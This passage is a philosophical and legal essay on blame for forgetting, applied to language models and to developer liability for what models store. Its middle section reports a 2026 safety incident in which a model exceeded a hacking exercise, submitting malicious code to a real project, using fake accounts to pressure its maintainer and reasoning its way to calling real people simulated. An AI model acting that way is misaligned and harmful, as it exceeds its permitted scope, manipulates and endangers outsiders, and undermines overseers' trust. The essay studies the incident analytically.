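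Rik Peels replies that beliefs can guide people without being conscious. Someone who goes to the park because she needs a break may also be going because her friends are often there, even though she isn't thinking about them. That seems right, but it doesn't help much with Alessandra, because the problem in her case is that her belief about the dog had no influence on what she did inside the school.

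Tracing excuses many people, because wrongdoers seldom think at the time that they are doing wrong, and Rosen and Zimmerman apply the argument to bad moral beliefs as well as false factual ones. It also seems to let someone escape blame by not thinking about what she is doing. Rosen and Zimmerman could answer that deciding not to think about it is a knowing wrong, but many people avoid awkward thoughts without deciding to. Both philosophers accept that many ordinary judgments of blame are mistaken, and anyone who finds that conclusion harder to believe than their premises will look for a premise to reject.

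Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless offer a milder version, in which it can be enough for blame that the person knew she risked forgetting. For example, a babysitter hears that a baby has an allergy. She knows she is forgetful but doesn't write the allergy down, and she later gives the baby the wrong food. She may be to blame even if it never occurred to her that she was doing anything wrong.

### Falling below a standard

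Sher and Randolph Clarke think Alessandra can be to blame even if she did nothing wrong earlier, because she should have remembered the dog and could have. In their view, she should have because keeping an animal safe in hot weather requires remembering where it is, and we can demand whatever awareness people need to carry out their duties. She could have because her memory works normally, and the row at the school was distracting but not overwhelming enough to stop her from using it. Clarke adds that she need not be to blame for the forgetting itself. If it fell short of the awareness we can demand of her, she can still be to blame for leaving the dog in the van.

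Neil Levy objects that nobody has that sort of control over remembering. Alessandra could have decided to set an alarm, but she couldn't have decided to think of the dog, because she would already have had to be thinking of it. Whether she remembers it at the right moment is therefore partly luck, and it isn't reasonable to require someone to be lucky. If her memory is reliable, we can reasonably expect her to remember, but only in the sense that we expect a train to be on time, and we don't think a late train deserves blame.

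It is also hard to say what she *could* have remembered. Sher's test is whether she would have remembered in a suitable range of other situations, but the result depends on which situations count. She would nearly always have remembered on afternoons when somebody mentioned a pet, but might hardly ever have done so on afternoons as fraught as this one. Cues raised the same difficulty, since a person can retrieve almost anything she has stored if she gets enough help. Clarke looks instead at how she has done in the past, but someone with a good memory can have a poor record if she doesn't much care about the thing she keeps forgetting.

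Sher also has to explain what makes the lapse Alessandra's own, rather than something that happened to her. He thinks it came from traits that make her the person she is, such as concern for her children and anxiety about conflict, which needn't be faults. Angela Smith objects that it isn't enough for a person's traits to have caused a lapse, because the lapse has to be connected to what that person judges important.

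### What fails to occur to someone

Smith's own view is that we can blame people for some kinds of forgetting because what occurs to us depends partly on what we care about. A man who forgets a close friend's birthday didn't choose to forget it, but the friend may reasonably be hurt, because it suggests that she doesn't matter much to him. One forgotten birthday is weak evidence of that, but if he forgets hers every year and never forgets his boss's, she has grounds to blame him.

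Alessandra's case is the obvious difficulty for Smith's view, since nothing suggests that she cared too little about the dog. Parents have similarly left children they adored in hot cars. A defender of the view can say that such people aren't to blame, which gives up the judgment that made the case interesting, or that they cared less than they thought, which is cruel and probably false in most cases.

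Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that people blame someone like Alessandra because they see a terrible result and wrongly infer that she didn't care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites contrary evidence from Samuel Murray and colleagues, who found in 2019 that people's judgments about forgetting depended mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, and less on how much concern she showed. This finding supports Sher and Clarke, at least if a theory of blame should fit ordinary judgments, though Levy denies that it should.

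### What to find out about a lapse

Rosen and Zimmerman would judge a lapse by whether an earlier choice caused it. Sher and Clarke would ask whether the person could have retrieved the information and had reason to look for it, and Smith would ask whether the lapse reflects an attitude. We can find out all four things without choosing between these theories.

| Lapse | Able to retrieve it? | Reason to look for it? | Result of an earlier choice? | Sign of an attitude? |
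|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alessandra forgets the dog | Yes, with the slightest reminder | Yes, because of the heat | No | No |
| The babysitter forgets the allergy | Probably | Yes, before every meal | Yes, if she knew the risk and wrote nothing down | Not by itself |
| A man forgets his friend's birthday | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes, if he remembers other people's |
| The man at the party can't recall "Jethro" | Not at that moment | Yes, and he was looking | No | No |

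The man at the party is the easiest to excuse, because he was already searching his memory and had little else to try, whereas Alessandra never began to search.

### Lapses in a model

The Boardwalk failure is like the one at the party. The question itself asks the model for a band, but the model can't get from the Boardwalk to Oasis. No earlier choice by the model caused this. Its developer chose the training text and may be partly to blame, but that is a separate matter. The pattern of mistakes doesn't suggest an attitude either. Models do worse on rare facts and reversed questions, a pattern that looks like the result of a badly indexed memory and has no obvious connection with anything a model might value.

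A closer match for Alessandra's case would be one in which a nurse asks a model to correct the spelling in a discharge letter. The letter prescribes two drugs that the model would call dangerous together if she asked. The model corrects the spelling and doesn't mention the drugs. The request didn't mention drug interactions, but a careful human assistant with the same knowledge might well have noticed this one.

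A tester could check whether the model's silence reflects more than poor retrieval by keeping the drugs the same and changing the circumstances. She could tell the model that the letter is only a draft, or that any query will make the letter miss the post. If the model misses obscure interactions and catches well-known ones whatever the circumstances, the problem is probably retrieval. If it mentions an interaction except when doing so would delay the letter, she has evidence about its priorities.

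### A model that attacked after learning that its target was real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that, to learn what models can do, the institute tests them with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

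UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst of these. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The attempt did no real-world harm. During the run, the model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

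Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident to see whether better information would have stopped it. When a model works on a long task, a summary periodically replaces the full record of what it has done. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "personas", and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the model was on the live public internet, that the maintainer was outside the exercise, and that the attack would affect real people. They then let the model continue, using a simulator to produce the internet's responses. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

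With about four clarifications, the model started to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But the clarifications did not change what it did. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs (the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it). Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. For three of those five, though, the mismatch between answers and actions nearly disappeared when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

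Mythos 5 attacked even though it had the relevant facts in the text it was working from and didn't need to recall them from its training. This is very different from forgetting a name, because the man at the party no longer has a problem once someone whispers "Jethro" to him.

It could still have been a lapse like Alessandra's, if the facts were in the summary but the model didn't take them into account while it was busy. A direct question about harm would then have reminded it. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. Models can consider things without writing them down, so this doesn't prove that harm went unconsidered in the other runs. Even if it did, the model had much more reason to think about the maintainer than Alessandra had to think about the dog, because its own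 actions were what endangered him, while the danger to the dog was unrelated to what was occupying her. On Smith's view, a person who deceived a stranger for hours without ever thinking about the stranger's interests would be guilty of something worse than forgetfulness.

The researchers also tried adding a separate section to the summary, headed with an instruction not to attack. The model then attacked in only three of 25 runs. It isn't clear why this worked so much better, because the heading also repeated that the accounts were real and outside the exercise. Perhaps the model obeys a prohibition but gives little weight to a stranger's interests. Or perhaps it had overlooked the scattered clarifications but noticed the prominent heading, in which case the earlier attacks look more like carelessness. Putting the same facts under an equally prominent heading, without the prohibition, would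 help distinguish these explanations.

Other results make mere carelessness less likely. The researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each step of its attack, and its answers described him as simulated more often as the attack went on. But another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had found along the way, and classified the findings as evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and as evidence for a link in only one.

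Mythos 5 gave some very poor reasons. It often argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because his project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although plenty of human programmers use Claude. In about one answer in eight, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial. (It was 2026.)

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reached the conclusion that would let it carry on with its task. They point out that every clearly invalid argument they found was for the maintainer being simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and good arguments are easier to find for a true conclusion than for a false one. The change during the attack is better evidence. The man at the party gains nothing when he gropes for a name and comes up with "Jeremy", whereas Mythos 5's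 mistakes were convenient. They may not have been lies, though, since a liar has to believe the opposite of what he says, and the model may have believed what it said while it was attacking.

### Can a model deserve blame?

The replay shows a good deal about how Mythos 5 behaves, but blame requires more than behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes moral responsibility from causal responsibility, which a storm can have for the damage it causes.

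Rosen and Zimmerman would blame the model only if it had been conscious of doing wrong. In one run where it attacked, its thinking included "it's public GitHub, careful — but this is presumably staged" (GitHub is the site that hosts the software). In a person, that would be a conscious worry, quickly dismissed, but nobody knows whether any of it was conscious in the model.

A model could more easily meet Sher's requirement that a lapse come from whatever normally produces the agent's thoughts and actions. But a satnav that directs a driver into a river also makes its mistake through its normal workings, and nobody thinks it is to blame. Sher does say that a responsible agent must meet other conditions too, but the satnav example suggests that those conditions, more than this one, determine whether an agent is responsible, which is roughly Smith and Levy's complaint.

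Smith's own view would require the model to judge that some things matter more than others. Mythos 5 behaved like an agent that put finishing the exercise above a stranger's interests. But a system could behave that way without judging anything important, so the replay can't establish whether Mythos 5 makes such judgments.

William FitzPatrick's account of culpable ignorance may fit the case best. FitzPatrick thinks that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from faults such as overconfidence and dismissiveness, even if they don't recognise these as faults. His example is Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who believes that his methods are acceptably aggressive. Levy replies that Potter sees nothing wrong with how he thinks, so from his own point of view he has no reason to change, and we can't reasonably expect him to. That defence would work less well for Mythos 5, because it often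 said, when the researchers asked, that the attack would harm a real person, so if it can have reasons at all, it had an easily accessible reason to change.

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it is likely to do, not whether it deserves blame. If the model fails to recall a band, she learns only that it may miss the same fact when asked the same way. The replay suggests a much broader problem, that Mythos 5 may attack outsiders during a difficult task and find reasons to think they aren't real.

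Järviniemi and colleagues tested how widespread this was by running models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. When Mythos 5 held back, the main reason it gave in its thinking was usually a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise. So even on runs where neither model attacked, their reasoning suggested that Mythos 5 would be more likely to attack if the obstacle were removed. The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, and nobody yet knows how much of their restraint would remain outside a test.

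## What must developers answer for when a model stores something it rarely reveals?

A court can hold a developer liable for what a model does without deciding whether the model deserves blame. But the court often has to decide what the developer knew, and in law, more than one state of mind counts as knowledge.

Suppose a model has stored the fact that two drugs are dangerous together but sometimes tells nurses that they are safe. The developer has actual knowledge of the problem if its engineers have read complaints about it. It has constructive knowledge if nobody there noticed but a reasonable developer would have, which lawyers often express as "knew or should have known". Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding actual knowledge, as when a manager strongly suspects that the model makes such mistakes and cancels a test to avoid confirming it.

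The US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A company had bought a rival's deep fryer in Hong Kong, copied it, and asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Under this test, a developer that never thought of testing for drug interactions is not wilfully blind, though it may well be careless.

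The nurse's lawyer might simply argue that the developer knew about the interaction because the model had stored it and the model belongs to the developer. Courts have faced similar arguments about a bank and a trading program.

### Knowledge spread across a bank or built into a program

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. In the 1980s a customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for a smaller amount. The bank didn't report the withdrawals, and a jury convicted it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld the judge's instruction that the jury could add up what the employees knew. If one employee knew part of the reporting rule and another knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. Prosecutors still had to prove that the bank broke the rule wilfully,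 but flagrant indifference to its duties could be enough. Other courts have been more cautious. In 2010 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let the government combine what innocent employees knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

Adding up employees' knowledge could matter a good deal to an AI developer. Its researchers may know that the model often fails on reversed questions, while its sales staff know that hospitals use it to check prescriptions. Adding the model's parameters to the total is a much bigger step. Everything in the bank's total was something a person knew and could have told a colleague, but no one at the developer could have read the drug interaction out of the parameters, which have no index to what they store.

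In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal decided what a company knew when a program had acted for it. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange had cut off its market prices, and B2C2's trading program sold ether for about 250 times what it was worth. B2C2's programmer had set that price as a fallback for when market data was missing. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 knew it. Nobody at B2C2 was watching the trades happen, so a four-to-one majority looked at what the programmer had known or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He hadn't foreseen that buyers would trade at that price by mistake, so Quoine had no right to cancel.

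The majority's reason was that the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. A language model that always takes the most likely token is deterministic too. But the programmer chose B2C2's fallback price, whereas no one chose "the Stone Roses" as the answer to the Boardwalk question. A court that looks for a belief the developers held about one band or one pair of drugs will usually find none. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. That test is easier to apply to a language model, and it would count against a developer whose records plainly showed the model reassuring nurses about dangerous drugs.

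### Does a model contain personal data?

Privacy regulators have had to decide whether information held in a model's parameters counts as stored. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person but not anonymous information, so a developer has far fewer duties if its finished model is anonymous.

A model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, according to *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The Board says personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if the developer never meant the model to repeat it. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data from the parameters or obtain it,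 on purpose or by accident, by asking the model questions. Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. They may expect tougher testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can reach.

Under this test, a model can be anonymous even if its parameters retain some trace of a person, as long as nobody could reasonably extract it. A model can also stop being anonymous without any change to its parameters, because each new elicitation method adds to the means that people are likely to use. Showing that the model was only guessing may not excuse the developer, since the EDPB mentions inaccurate data that a model has statistically inferred. If the developer's documents don't show that it took effective measures, a regulator may conclude that it has broken its duty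 to demonstrate compliance.

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view five months earlier. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data. It counts stored information as personal data only if the information itself points to a particular person, as a library card number does. A model breaks the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns that "ller" often follows "Mü". The authority reasons that this is a pattern in the German language and contains no information about Ms Müller.

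By the same argument, a computer file containing her medical history would hold no personal data, because it too is a row of numbers that mean nothing individually. The authority replies, in effect, that a file can be turned back into exactly the text that went in, while no key can restore a model's training text and the model generates each answer anew. That difference is real, but it shows only that the model isn't a complete copy, and even a single sentence about her illness would be personal data.

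The authority argues more convincingly that, in practice, extracting training text usually takes a targeted attack, which requires expertise, may be illegal, and produces output that can't be checked without the original text. Suppose a model gives a private person's phone number once in 10,000 tries. Someone who tries 10,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, but will also see thousands of wrong numbers and may not be able to tell which is right. The argument is much weaker for famous people, since GPT-4 named most celebrities' parents when Berglund and colleagues asked it ordinary questions.

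The law firm VISCHER takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the key that identifies a person, and considers for each application whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that prompt.

The disagreement affects who has to act. If a chatbot says something false about a woman, the Hamburg DPA would let her demand that the company correct the output, but not the model. It also holds that a company can lawfully use a model that another developer trained unlawfully. Under the EDPB's opinion, if such a model still holds personal data, regulators should ask whether the company properly checked how the developer made it.

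In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which cover data in general. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. If this applies to models, the parameters could be personal data for a developer that still has the training text, but not for a customer who can only use the model through a filtered chat window. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy (2026), so the final version may differ.

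### Lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

Copyright protects a song's lyrics but not facts about the band, so a developer doesn't infringe copyright by storing where Oasis first played. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled on the lyrics of nine German songs in a case that GEMA, a German music rights society, brought against OpenAI.

Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that simply asking for the text or refrain of a named song was enough to retrieve the lyrics. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and the court considered them too long and complex for the model to have produced them by coincidence. Mondaq reports that token probabilities were often close to 100%.

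The court asked whether the model held the lyrics in a form from which someone could reproduce them. In Taylor Wessing's (2025) translation, the judges call the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the models and leave open how memorisation works in detail. According to CMS, it didn't matter that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters. GEMA also didn't have to identify the particular data that held them. The court thus accepted retrieval as proof of storage, much as memory researchers do, and had good reason to rule out guessing.

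The court also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, it did so because the prompts were simple and because OpenAI had chosen the training text and was responsible for the models' design.

A model that rarely reveals a song would be a harder case. Suppose it produces the second verse only after a user types in the first. By the court's reasoning, the second verse is just as firmly fixed in the parameters. But the user has done more to extract it, so the developer could more plausibly blame the user for the output. A tester would also have to discount any chorus the user had typed in.

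The ruling isn't final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists it as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, said at the end of July that the appeal was still going on. By then GEMA had also won most of a Munich case against Suno, a company that generates music, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". That judgment can also be appealed. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model reproduces news articles, though the court doesn't have to follow that advice.

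A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a case that the photo agency Getty Images had brought against Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy". According to *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026), Getty reasoned that making the model's weights in the UK would have infringed its copyright.

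*High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an infringing copy. But her test was whether the model contains a copy, and she found that Stable Diffusion "does not store or reproduce any copyright works (and has never done so)" (quoted in Engadget, *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

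The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA typed in prompts and got the lyrics back. Getty's argument didn't depend on getting a photograph back, since Getty maintains that an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). A judge could consistently hold that one model contains lyrics it reproduces when prompted and that another doesn't contain photographs nobody has shown it can reproduce. However, Stable Diffusion had produced images bearing Getty's watermark, so it had evidently retained at least the watermark. Mondaq reports that the judge held Stability responsible for those images under trade mark law because the company controlled the training data.

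Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because the point was "both novel and important", according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the appeal was heard in 2026. Even if Getty wins on the meaning of "copy", it must also show that Stability knew or had reason to believe that the model was one, a requirement set out in Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. A published method for extracting photographs from a model would give an importer reason to believe that the model was a copy.

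### The duty to look

If developers were liable only for what they knew, they could limit their liability by testing as little as possible. Holding them liable for what they should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge, reduces that incentive, and lawmakers can reduce it further by requiring tests. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing.

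The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to test models with techniques that reduce the risk of missing a model's abilities or being deceived by it. These techniques include fine-tuning, better prompts, extra tools and more computation for each answer. At a minimum, testers should try as hard as the people who might realistically misuse the model, and test it in settings like those where customers will use it.

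Companies take a similar approach in their own frameworks, which they write themselves and can change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) says that tests should approximate everything a relevant attacker could get out of a model, using a version that rarely refuses. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* told testers to assume that attackers might steal the model or get round its safeguards, and so to test versions without those safeguards. It also called for informal forecasts of how much the results might rise with better elicitation before the next full round of tests.

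All of these rules mainly concern catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. None would obviously require a developer to find out that its model fails to report a drug interaction it has stored when a nurse names the drugs in the wrong order. The nurse or her patient would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

### How much testing is enough?

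An American judge, Learned Hand, gave the best-known answer for carelessness in general in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A precaution is worth taking, and someone who omits it is negligent, if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance a model has a dangerous ability that would do £100 million of damage if nobody found it. A round of testing costs £500,000, finds the ability 60% of the time when it is there, and raises false alarms in 20% of models without it. The first round would prevent an expected 0.10 × 0.60 × £100 million = £6 million of damage, so the developer should clearly run it. Each round that finds nothing halves the odds that the ability is there.

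| Rounds that have found nothing | Chance that the model has the ability | Damage another round would be expected to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | £6 million |
| 1 | 5.3% | £3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.7% | £1.6 million |
| 3 | 1.4% | £0.8 million |
| 4 | 0.7% | £0.4 million |

The developer should therefore run a fourth round but not a fifth. This assumes that the rounds fail independently. They may not, so after one or two failures the money is probably better spent on a different method. The formula also depends on an estimate of P, which is what developers find hardest to know, and a developer that chooses its own estimate can justify almost any budget.

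Doing what competitors do is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand considered tugs that had lost barges of coal in a storm after missing the weather forecast because they had no working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but he held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A court could similarly find that developers should test whether their models can recall drug interactions in both directions, even if none of them currently does.

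### When a later method finds what an earlier one missed

Suppose a developer did everything it reasonably could before releasing a model in January, and in June somebody published a method that drew out a dangerous ability or exposed a recall failure. Under an ordinary negligence rule, a court judges the developer's care by what the developer could have known at the time. The developer therefore isn't liable for harm before June, and the people harmed bear the loss.

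Copyright can put more of the risk on the developer. A German court can order a company to stop infringing even if it wasn't at fault, although damages require intent or negligence. If a new prompt made the model reproduce a tenth song, GEMA could ask for an order covering it without showing that OpenAI should have found it earlier. On privacy, the EDPB warns that passing tests against widely known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks, so a developer that relied on such tests can't assume its work is finished.

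The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the product was under its control, unless the country concerned has removed that defence.

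The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, whether or not the manufacturer had read it. In a 1997 case about the previous directive, the EU's top court added that the knowledge had to be accessible. Its adviser had contrasted a study in an international English-language journal with one that a researcher in Manchuria had published in Chinese in a local journal. AI researchers publish most of their methods openly online, so few of them would count as inaccessible.

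The words "under its control" could matter most for models. A company loses control of a toaster when it sells it, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can keep changing it. Once the June method is public, such a company could hardly claim that nobody could find the defect, and it would have to test again. Similarly, a developer that has signed the Code of Practice must update its safety report on a model if, for example, better evaluation methods give it reason to doubt the earlier conclusions. But a developer that let people download the parameters can't withdraw or repair the copies they already have.

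The nurse's patient would have a stronger claim than these rules might suggest. The developer couldn't argue that science hadn't yet discovered the interaction, because the model had learned it from published text. It would have to argue that nobody could have discovered the model's failure to recall it. That would be hard to argue for a well-known pair of drugs, because researchers already test facts in both directions by asking ordinary questions. The argument might succeed for an obscure pair among the many thousands that a hospital might prescribe together, and the patient would then bear the loss.
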